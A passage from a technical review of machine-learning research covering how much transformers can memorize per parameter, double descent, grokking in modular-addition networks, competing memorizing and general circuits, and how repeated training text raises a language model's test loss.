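They trained transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on such data, for a million updates each. Every model with enough capacity stored the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter when the models used 16-bit numbers. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. When trained on twice as many sequences, it could store only about half of the information in each, on average.

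The team checked this by fixing the number of sequences at 4,096 and varying their length. A model with about 660,000 parameters should hold roughly 2.4 million bits. It stored almost all of the 1.44 million bits in the 32-token sequences, and 2.29 million of the 2.88 million bits in the 64-token sequences.

Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubles the model's size on disk, but it raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training uses few of the extra bits to store data. Capacity also varied with the model's shape, from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision. Morris and colleagues treat their measurements as lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

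### The peak at full capacity

Morris and colleagues then compared the information in each dataset with the model's capacity. On random tokens, test loss rose as the dataset's information approached that capacity and fell quickly once the information exceeded it. They found the same sample-wise double descent on web text, using the reference model to estimate how much information the text contained.

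This resembles the effective model complexity of Barak and his co-authors, but is measured in bits instead of examples. Measuring in bits makes it possible to predict where the peak will be. For the model with 6.86 million parameters, it should come at around 36,000 random sequences.

Morris and colleagues theorize that test loss falls again because a model that can no longer store examples individually has to share information between them to save capacity, which leads to generalization. The idea is plausible for text. If a thousand passages contain the same phrase, storing it once takes fewer bits than storing it a thousand times.

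But test loss also fell on random sequences, which have no common patterns to learn. The best possible prediction for a new random token gives every candidate a probability of 1/2,048, for a loss of 11 bits. No model can do better on average, so the second descent on random tokens must be a fall towards 11 bits from a higher loss, as the model becomes less confident about tokens it can't predict.

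Confident predictions produce a high loss when they are wrong. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other 2,047. On new random data, its loss is about 14.3 bits per token. At 99.9% confidence, the loss is about 21 bits. A model that is only just able to store its training sequences needs confident predictions for them, and it can make similarly confident predictions on new sequences. If the training set is larger than the model can store, the model has to be less confident even on the training data.

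This effect can be large in image classifiers. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a test loss of 2.30 nats. Near the interpolation threshold, individual networks had an average test loss of 8.66 nats, equivalent to giving the right label a probability of about 1 in 5,800.

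Cheng and Spiegel also trained networks with random noise added to each update, so that each network's parameters moved among many settings that fit the data reasonably well. When they averaged the predicted probabilities from eight such runs, the loss stayed near 2.30 and the peak disappeared. The individual networks were presumably confident about different wrong answers, which cancelled out. Averaging ordinary networks was less effective, and even with 16 of them, some of the rise towards the peak remained.

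On text, the second descent probably combines lower confidence with real learning. Morris and colleagues did not separate these effects, but one could do so by rescaling the confidence of a model near the peak and measuring how much of its excess loss disappears.

Their best evidence for sharing is that, for text, memorized information rises with dataset size and later falls, as if general patterns were replacing stored details. However, they measured this against a larger reference model, and the formula counts a passage only if the trained model predicts it better than the reference does. If the reference predicts a passage better, any details the smaller model has stored about it count as zero. Part of the fall may therefore come from the comparison.

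A model can generalize before it has filled its capacity, although a shortage of capacity may encourage generalization. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division, which reverses multiplication in an arithmetic where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime, like hours on a clock. Some of the models had an estimated capacity well above the information in the training set, yet they learned the general rule without memorizing the data first.

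### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had found a lower capacity, about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters on short biographies of invented people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Each person's details carry 47.6 bits, not counting the name. None of the models stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter.

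Reaching 2 bits per parameter required training on each fact 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, the capacity fell to about 1 bit. Morris and colleagues trained for a million updates with 2,048 sequences each, or about two billion presentations in total. For a dataset of 36,000 sequences, that is about 57,000 presentations of each sequence.

The two teams also count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and the facts, although a model also needs parameters for the English sentences around them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored the facts in a more useful form than a string of text, because after further training on questions and answers, a model could answer a question about a person's birthday.

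Training time and English don't seem to explain the whole gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used facts with no English, each made of a random subject, relation and object. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. On their larger datasets, the smallest model that could learn every fact stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

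Allen-Zhu and Li's test is stricter because a model must recall every fact perfectly, while the measure of Morris and colleagues also counts partial recall of sequences. This probably accounts for some of the difference between their results. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models achieved near-perfect recall only when the facts came to at most 1.8 bits per parameter, somewhat below the maximum of 2.3.

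Basareh and colleagues also report that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width. Whether this beats a fixed number of bits per parameter depends on which parameters one counts. Their largest dataset has 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The model that learned it had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which is the list of vectors for its vocabulary. If those parameters had stored all the facts, each would have held about 150 bits, more than a 32-bit number can hold. The embedding table, which has some 316,000 parameters and grows with every new subject, must have stored most of the facts.

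They criticize Morris and colleagues for limited tuning and for using a fixed number of updates, which means that a model sees each sequence fewer times as the dataset grows. On the largest datasets, with 4 and 8 million sequences, a model saw each sequence only about 500 and 250 times, so it stored less than its capacity. But Morris and colleagues define capacity as the most that a model stores on any dataset, so these runs don't lower their estimate.

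Some estimates are much lower. Song and Ye used the same measure as Morris and colleagues and found 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer transformers that had to learn one random label per example. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter for models trained on random 100-bit strings, some of which appeared far more often than others. Outside language models, *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* describes a small network that learned a random table of ones and zeros at about 2 bits per parameter. The best solution its author could construct by hand stored only 1.58, so it is unclear how the network stored more.

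| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit precision | 3.8 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit precision | 3.5–3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, with perfect recall | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits, unequal frequencies | 0.5–1 |
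| Song and Ye | One random label per example | 0.785 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two best-known estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is reasonable for thoroughly trained models. The lower figures suggest that capacity depends heavily on the form of the data and the training, so 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't apply to every transformer.

### Which data gets the space

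Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, at seven junk tokens for each useful one. This reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000 exposures. Putting a special token in front of every useful text cut the reduction at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The useful facts could therefore fit, and much of the loss came from how training allocated the model's capacity.

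Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this kind of competition between common and rare tasks. They began with a mixture of linear regression tasks that share one layer with room for N features. They proved that the best such layer keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task.

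Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and that the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A layer with room for four features will therefore use all four for the common task and learn nothing about the rare one, however much data it gets. A layer with room for five will also learn the first feature of the rare task.

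The same competition takes place during training. Each task changes the weights in proportion to its remaining error. In a narrow model, the common tasks always have some error left, so their updates keep overwriting what the model has just learned from a rare example. A wide model learns the common tasks almost completely, so their updates become weak and the model can build on what it learned from earlier examples of the rare task.

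Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow models forgot what they learned from each batch before the next one arrived, while wide models retained enough to improve from batch to batch.

They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with an invented task, which was to compare pairs drawn from 100 tokens with a hidden order. Larger models could learn the task when it appeared less often in the training data. They also got new pairs right, so they had learned the order and not just the training pairs. As in the regression experiments, long gaps between batches of examples made learning worse, even at the same overall frequency.

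The direct evidence of interference in the language models is weaker. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the weight changes caused by ordinary text aligned with the changes that would improve the comparison task. In a model with a billion parameters, the two were almost at right angles (average cosine close to zero). In a model with 20 million, the cosine was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A positive cosine would, if anything, help the task, so the case for interference depends on the large variation from batch to batch. The measurement also covers only one task and selected neurons in the first layer.

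In these experiments, the rare task is a general rule, and the network learns whatever is common instead. Even a general rule goes unlearned if it reduces the training loss too little. Similarly, in Jermyn's autoencoder, a repeated example replaced a general feature once the example had appeared enough times. A frequently repeated passage is common data, and storing it can reduce the loss more than learning a rare rule does.

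Huang and colleagues point out that memorization can also support general learning, because a model that remembers individual examples for longer can gather enough of them to find the rule they share. Nguyen and colleagues found that a general mechanism also helps memorization. Halfway through training, they replaced all their random strings with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, but the models learned the new strings much faster than the first set. The largest one-layer models could store some of the new strings after seeing them once.

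A transformer layer contains attention heads and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Nguyen and colleagues found that the heads had learned a reusable way of telling strings apart, while the MLP stored the strings. After training on a second set of strings, the model had forgotten the first. When they restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights, it recalled the first set at better than chance. The division isn't strict in every transformer, since Allen-Zhu and Li removed the MLPs and still found that the model stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Where the division holds, stored text would compete less directly for weights with circuits made of attention heads, such as the induction head.

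### Gigabytes of storage and terabytes of text

The Llama 3 family of language models, released in 2024, includes a model with 8 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits, it could store 2 gigabytes. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues put at around 7 terabytes. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, and with its whole capacity used for memorizing, the model could store only about one bit for every 500 tokens. By this measure, its training set is far larger than the size at which test loss peaks.

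Morris and colleagues also predicted how well someone could guess, from a model's loss on a passage, whether the passage was in its training data. They based the prediction on the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of its dataset, and results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters mostly agreed to within a few percentage points. For models trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter, they predict that guesses about an average passage will be no better than chance. The Llama model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

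Even a model with far too little capacity to store its training text may be able to store the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li's rough guess is that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold if it saw each fact enough times during training.

Models also don't divide their storage evenly. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could store. Of the twenty passages it memorized best, 17 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese or Hebrew, that had slipped into the dataset. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. None of these passages had a duplicate in the training data. Real training data repeats some facts far more than others. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large crawl of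 the web might show a model the capital of the United States a million times.

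## Memorizing and general circuits in modular addition

A network with more capacity than its training data requires can memorize every training answer. Small transformers trained on modular addition do this at first, but thousands of epochs later they replace the memorized answers with a general rule. Researchers know how these networks compute the rule, so they can track it separately from memorization during training.

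Modular addition wraps around at a fixed prime, so with a prime of 113, adding 100 and 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and researchers train a network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on several tables of this kind. In their best-known run, they trained a transformer on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 updates. Test accuracy hardly improved for 100,000 updates, then approached 100% after about a million. They called this sudden, delayed rise in test accuracy grokking.

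The test loss in the same run fell, rose until about update 100,000, and then fell again. This is epoch-wise double descent without any wrong labels, which Barak and his co-authors never saw in their image classifiers or translation models. Grokking takes longer with less data. On one table, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose together.

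### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the addition table. The model represents numbers as rotations. If you turn a clock hand from 12 by 9 hours and then by 5, it ends at 2, with no separate step for wrapping around.

The network does this at several speeds, or frequencies. At frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs using the identity

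cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, which is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the sum runs over the frequencies. For the right answer, every cosine is 1.

This network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At k = 14, for example, an answer off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right one.

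Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else cut the test loss by 70%. Four networks with other random starting weights used the same method with different frequencies. However, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites earlier work in which some networks learned a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza".

### The circuit grows before test accuracy jumps

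Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure the general circuit and the memorized answers separately. The restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general circuit improves. The excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network fits its training data without the general circuit.

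For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training data. The training loss and excluded loss fell together, while the restricted loss stayed high. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually came to rely on the general circuit. The sum of its squared weights also fell, which suggested that weight decay was driving the change.

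Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. The jump in test accuracy therefore came at the end of a slow process. Until then, the memorizing circuit presumably gave high scores to wrong answers for new sums, and these outweighed the scores for the right answers.

These measures are limited in practice because the researchers had to know the final network's frequencies before they could look for them earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes this limit as typical. Nanda and colleagues also couldn't predict when a network would suddenly generalize.

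### Why the general circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network keeps changing after it fits its training data. They start from the fact that training loss keeps falling after accuracy reaches 100%, because the loss is also lower when the network is more confident in the right answer. If the right answer's score is 10 above each of the other 112 scores, the loss is about 0.005 nats, and if it is 20 above, the loss is about 0.0000002 nats. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, which usually requires larger weights.

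Weight decay pushes the other way because it penalizes large weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces a given score with small weights. If the network contains both a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general one, strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one can keep the same confidence on the training data with a smaller penalty. Gradient descent therefore shifts weight towards the general circuit. The memorizing circuit comes first only because the network learns it faster.

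They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength: a general table that was correct on all inputs, and another that was correct only on the training data. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation produced grokking. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both learned at the same speed, test loss fell immediately.

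The general circuit should be more efficient because it can add, so it already gives the right answer to a new training example and doesn't have to change. A memorizing circuit has to store the new answer, which requires larger weights to stay as confident about the answers it already stores.

Suppose each stored answer adds one unit to the sum of squared weights and the general circuit needs 1,500 units. Memorizing then takes fewer units than the general circuit with 1,000 examples and more with 4,000. The two are equal at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size. In a real network, the sum of squared weights needed for memorizing may not grow linearly with the number of examples. Changing the strength of the weight decay rescales the penalty for both circuits, so on this account it shouldn't change the critical dataset size much.

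### Tests of the critical dataset size

To measure how efficiently networks memorize, Varma and colleagues trained them on random labels. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same score. Networks that used almost only the rotation method needed weights of the same size however large the dataset was. Both results fit the theory, although efficiency varied a lot with the random starting weights.

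The team also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalize if its dataset shrank. They trained networks on the whole addition table and then continued training them on a small part of it. The networks had already learned every example in the smaller set. Yet when the set was small enough, test accuracy on the removed examples fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The team called this ungrokking. Test accuracy changed sharply at a particular set size, which was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. Ungrokking also occurred on many of the nine other tasks.

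Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, which could leave a network with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with partial generalization, or semi-grokking, including one with 83% test accuracy. This evidence is weaker, because many other runs paused at a middling accuracy and later generalized fully. A run with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before reaching 100%. The team suspects that many of the six would also have generalized fully with more training.

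The critical size also depends on where training starts. Networks that had already generalized fell to about 70% test accuracy when trained further on 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

In these experiments, the circuits compete over weight size. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the network can reduce its total loss by relying on the circuit that needs smaller ones. The circuits do not compete for a limited number of parameters. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 226,000 weights, and its training answers carry about 26,000 bits, so even at one bit per parameter it could store them eight times over. In Jermyn's autoencoder, by contrast, stored examples and features competed for limited capacity.

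### From training time to model size

Power and colleagues varied training time and dataset size, but most research on double descent varies the size of the model. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) proposed that the same process causes grokking and double descent. In their account, a network learns three kinds of pattern at different speeds. It first learns simple heuristics, which generalize well, then overfitted patterns, which generalize badly, and finally slow patterns, which generalize well and eventually dominate. If the heuristics work for many examples, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again. If they work for few, the early rise nearly disappears and the curve looks like grokking.

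In modular division, Davies and colleagues identified the heuristic that zero divided by anything is zero. Networks learned it early, which caused a small bump in test accuracy that Power and colleagues hadn't mentioned. Davies and colleagues also trained transformers of different widths for 400,000 updates each and found that test loss fell, rose steeply and fell again as width increased.

This model reproduces the shapes of the curves, but its learning speeds and dominant pattern are set by hand, so it doesn't explain why a general pattern should win. Chou and colleagues also found parallels between grokking and double descent in their work on features and readouts. Jeffares and colleagues found that in both, test error kept falling as the effective number of parameters at test inputs diverged from the number at training inputs.

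Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, used the idea of a critical dataset size to explain the effect of model size. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that wider networks could memorize more random answers, as expected, and also needed fewer examples to learn the rule. A network of width 32 needed about 4,000 examples to get nearly perfect test accuracy, and one of width 64 needed about 3,000.

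Memorization capacity therefore rises with model size, while the critical dataset size falls. The two curves cross, which divides the possible combinations of model size and dataset size into four regimes.

| Regime | Size of the training set | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than it can memorize | Memorizes part, then learns some of the rule | Width 8, 3,000 examples |
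| Ungrokking | Can memorize all, below the critical size | Memorizes and never generalizes | Width 32, 2,600 examples |
| Semi-grokking | Can memorize all, near the critical size | Memorizes, then partly generalizes | Width 32, 3,000 examples |
| Grokking | Can memorize all, above the critical size | Memorizes, then generalizes | Width 64, 3,000 examples |

Here "ungrokking" includes networks that never generalized, whereas Varma and colleagues used the word for networks that generalized and then stopped.

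Progression and grokking both improve test accuracy, but for different reasons. In progression, the network can't memorize all the training data, so it has to learn some of the rule to lower its training loss, and its weights grow. In grokking, the network already fits the training data, and its weights shrink as the general circuit, which can fit the data with smaller weights, replaces the memorizing one. Morris and colleagues similarly propose that a shortage of capacity leads to generalization, as happens in progression.

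Double descent follows if a small dataset stays the same size while the network grows. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy first rose with width because the smallest networks couldn't memorize them all. It then fell to zero for widths of 24 to 40, where networks could memorize all the answers and doing so was more efficient than learning the rule. In still wider networks, the critical dataset size came down towards 2,600 and accuracy rose again. With 3,000 examples, there was a smaller dip between widths 28 and 36. With 4,000 or 5,000, there was no dip, because the dataset was already above the critical size for any network that could memorize it.

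Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip, since the general circuit should need more capacity. They changed the task to (a + b)² modulo 113 and kept the 3,000 examples. Test accuracy now fell to zero at width 24. The test does not fully isolate the effect of a harder rule, because squares modulo 113 take only 57 values. Each answer therefore carries about one bit less and takes less capacity to memorize, which could also deepen the dip.

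The mechanism differs from that in linear regression, where a model near the threshold fits noise with very large weights. In modular addition, the training labels are all correct, and test accuracy is low over a range of widths where memorizing is more efficient than generalizing. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than loss, so their curves don't show how high the loss would rise.

They also do not explain why wider networks have a lower critical size. Some of the effect may come from the length of training. Varma and colleagues trained a network of width 128 on 1,532 examples, and it generalized only after 18 million epochs. In a shorter experiment, it would have counted as a network that memorizes or partly generalizes.

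### Adding a task with no rule

Huang and colleagues then trained networks on two tasks at once. One was addition, with 3,000 examples, and the other was subtraction with 3,000 to 6,000 random answers, which a network could only memorize. A + or − symbol in the input indicated the task. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than one that could learn addition alone.

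Huang and colleagues argue that the random task prevents the network from dropping its memorizing circuit, so only a very large network has parameters left for the general circuit. But a simple shortage of parameters is hard to reconcile with the network sizes. Three thousand sums and 6,000 random answers carry about 61,000 bits. At 0.5 bits per parameter, the lowest estimate in the previous section, about 120,000 parameters could store them all. The smallest network in the experiment has at least 30,000 parameters, and one 1,570 times larger has nearly 50 million. Doubling the number of random answers also made little difference to the size required.

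Another experiment suggests that the two tasks interfere with each other. Huang and colleagues divided the neurons of each MLP into two groups, one for addition and one for the random task. Addition then emerged in much smaller networks, even though the total number of neurons was unchanged. Weight decay may also contribute, because if the network has to maintain a memorizing circuit anyway, storing the sums in the same circuit may add little to the weight penalty.

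### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok without weight decay, which is the main difficulty for the efficiency account. Power and colleagues' best-known run used none, although they found elsewhere that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without regularization, but they trained for 40,000 epochs rather than a million updates. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does.

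*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a reason why grokking often fails without regularization. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so once the right answer's score is far enough ahead of the others, rounding makes the loss exactly zero and learning stops. Networks trained with a modified loss that avoids these rounding errors grokked on several standard tasks without regularization, and their weights didn't shrink rapidly as they generalized.

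This shows that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is necessary for grokking. It doesn't rule out a role for efficiency, the ratio of score to weight size, because an efficient circuit could still replace a less efficient one while the total size of the weights grows.

Researchers disagree about how far weight size controls the delay in grokking. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark explain the delay by how training and test loss depend on weight size. They induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still considered the causal link unclear. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests the link directly by rescaling the weights after each update to hold their overall size fixed, and concludes that weight size determines how long the delay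 lasts.

The strength of weight decay also seems to matter more than Varma and colleagues' theory allows. When Nanda and colleagues changed the prime from 113 to 53, their networks generalized only after they increased the weight decay fivefold. The theory could explain this as a difference in speed, since stronger weight decay makes the transition faster. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports a threshold of weight decay for forming the rotation circuit. Too much weight decay is also harmful. In a sweep of 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports that some networks fitted their training data and then lost the fit.

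Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose an alternative explanation that doesn't require weight decay. In their account, a network begins with lazy training, which relies on its initial features, and only later learns better ones. This delays generalization if the initial features suit the task badly and the dataset is large enough to generalize from, but not so large that test loss follows training loss throughout. This account and that of Varma and colleagues could both be right, since Varma and colleagues assume that the general circuit is slow to learn without explaining why, and Kumar and colleagues offer a reason.

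Grokking doesn't require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. They suggest that it can occur in any model whose search for a solution balances error against complexity. If so, competition between circuits would be one version of a broader process.

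Language models have many circuits with different speeds and efficiencies, so Varma and colleagues don't expect these models to switch between circuits as sharply as networks trained on modular addition. They also suggest that efficiency could explain a finding about induction heads in small transformers. The transformers first learned in context and later relied on answers stored in their weights, but they kept learning in context when training included weight decay.

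## How a repeated slice of text raises a language model's loss

The networks that learned modular addition trained on every example thousands of times. A language model trains on most of its text only once, but some documents recur because filters miss copies of web pages and developers sometimes repeat good sources, such as Wikipedia, on purpose. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a small slice of the training text recurs many times and the rest appears only once.

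### The worst number of repeats

The Anthropic team trained transformers with roughly a million to a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The repeated fraction is the share of training tokens that come from repeated documents, and the repeat count is the number of times each of these documents appears. At a fixed repeated fraction, a higher repeat count means a smaller pool of repeated documents. With a repeated fraction of 10%, for example, a model might train on a pool of one billion tokens 10 times, or on one of 10 million tokens 1,000 times. The test text contained nothing from the pool.

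Repeating the text a few times or very many times did little harm, but the test loss rose sharply in between. For a model with 800 million parameters and repeated text making up 10% of its training tokens, the worst case was about 100 repeats of 0.1% of the data. The model's test loss was then nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters and no repeated text, even though the larger model had read 90 billion tokens of new text. Leaving out the repeated tenth would have done much less harm.

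The repeat count that did the most harm was lower for larger models. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models about half their size, while a billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, performance barely changed for models below 100 million parameters and fell most for models of around a billion parameters.

The damage peaked about where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, so the model could just barely fit that text and was still far from fitting the other 90 billion tokens. In the regression experiments with mixed data, an extra peak also appeared where the model could just barely fit one group of examples.

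Hernandez and colleagues also fitted the range of repeat counts that causes at least half of the maximum damage. For an 800-million-parameter model, the fitted range is about 40 to 1,800 repeats. Both ends of the range fall roughly with the square root of model size, which would make even two repeats harmful for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The team warns that this estimate assumes 100 billion training tokens, and that longer training would probably reduce the damage. The individual curves were noisy, and a trend appeared only after averaging them.

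### A peak at 90% and a plateau at 50%

These comparisons use models at the end of training. The team also tracked the test loss of 800-million-parameter models during training to see how the damage arises. With a repeated fraction of 90% and 100 to 10,000 repeats, the test loss fell, rose in the middle of training and fell again. This is true epoch-wise double descent, and it occurred without wrong labels, unlike in the image classifiers of Barak and his co-authors.

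When repeated text made up 50% of the training data, the test loss showed no such bump. In the worst affected models, it stopped falling for a long stretch and then started falling again. Hernandez and colleagues regard this plateau as a weaker form of the same phenomenon. The plateau likely occurred because the other half of the text was new, and learning from it lowered the test loss about as fast as memorization raised it.

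Some of the damage can remain after the repetition stops. At the worst repeat count, a model trained on 90% repeated text performed like one 73 times smaller. The team then trained such a model further on Python code without repeats. It soon forgot most of the repeated text, but on Python it still performed only as well as a model 1.6 times smaller trained on Python from scratch.

### Why memorizing can lower the training loss

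Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage by the "incentives" that the training loss creates. In round numbers, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and a 400-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.2. Perfectly memorized text has a loss of zero. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data, and this makes it as bad as the smaller model on everything else. Its average training loss is then

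0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training can therefore reward memorization even when it makes the model much worse on new text.

The same arithmetic works for other repeated fractions. If the repeated fraction is f, memorizing pays as long as the loss on the new text stays below

2.0/(1 − f).

Performing like a model half the size raises the loss on new text by 0.2 nats, so memorizing the repeated text in exchange for that increase lowers the average training loss only when the repeated fraction, f, is above about 9%. When f is 3%, memorizing lowers the average only if the loss on new text stays below about 2.06.

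The table compares these limits with the damage the team measured. Its conversions from loss to model size use the example's assumption that each halving of the model's size raises the loss by 10%.

| Repeated fraction | Highest loss at which memorizing pays | Equivalent reduction in model size | Measured reduction at the worst repeat count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.06 | 1.25 times | at most 1.15 times |
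| 10% | 2.22 | 2.2 times | about 2.4 times |
| 50% | 4.0 | about 150 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 20 | no effective limit | 73 times |

For small repeated fractions, the measured damage is close to the limit. At 10% it is slightly above the limit, possibly because the losses were rounded. For large fractions, the limit is too loose to be informative. A loss of 20 nats is far worse than the 10.8 nats a model would get by giving all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. So the argument explains why a 3% slice does limited harm, but not how much harm a 90% slice does.

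The argument also leaves out how training works. It compares two finished models, whereas gradient descent takes small steps from the current weights. The arithmetic doesn't show that memorizing the pool must make a model as bad as one half its size. If the model could store the pool without getting worse on new text, its training loss would be 1.8, so training should favour that solution if gradient descent can reach it.

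The repeat count doesn't appear in the arithmetic either. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks at an intermediate number of repeats because the model can then memorize the repeated pool but needs much of its capacity to do so. A large pool with few repeats would take too much capacity to memorize, and the model sees it too rarely. Memorizing a tiny pool with many repeats takes little capacity.

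### The 2026 re-test

A fixed budget of 100 billion tokens gives a billion-parameter model 100 tokens per parameter and a million-parameter model 100,000. Since 2022, researchers have often followed the Chinchilla rule of using about 20 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with budgets based on this rule.

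The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web text. Repeated text always made up 10% of the training data. To create it, they chose whole documents at random, repeated them up to 20,000 times, and shuffled the copies among the new documents. They also varied the length of training from a quarter of the recommended budget to four times as much, except for the largest model, which they trained only for the recommended length.

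The loss on new text again peaked at an intermediate repeat count. Across the 25 combinations of model size and training length, the highest loss was 1.0 to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. Many of the peaks were broad, and in some cases the loss recovered only slightly at high repeat counts. Each setting had a single training run, so the evidence that the peak is real is that it recurred across settings.

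The worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 in the 34-million-parameter model to about 155 in the 344-million-parameter one. For a model with N parameters, the team's fit is

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^−0.96.

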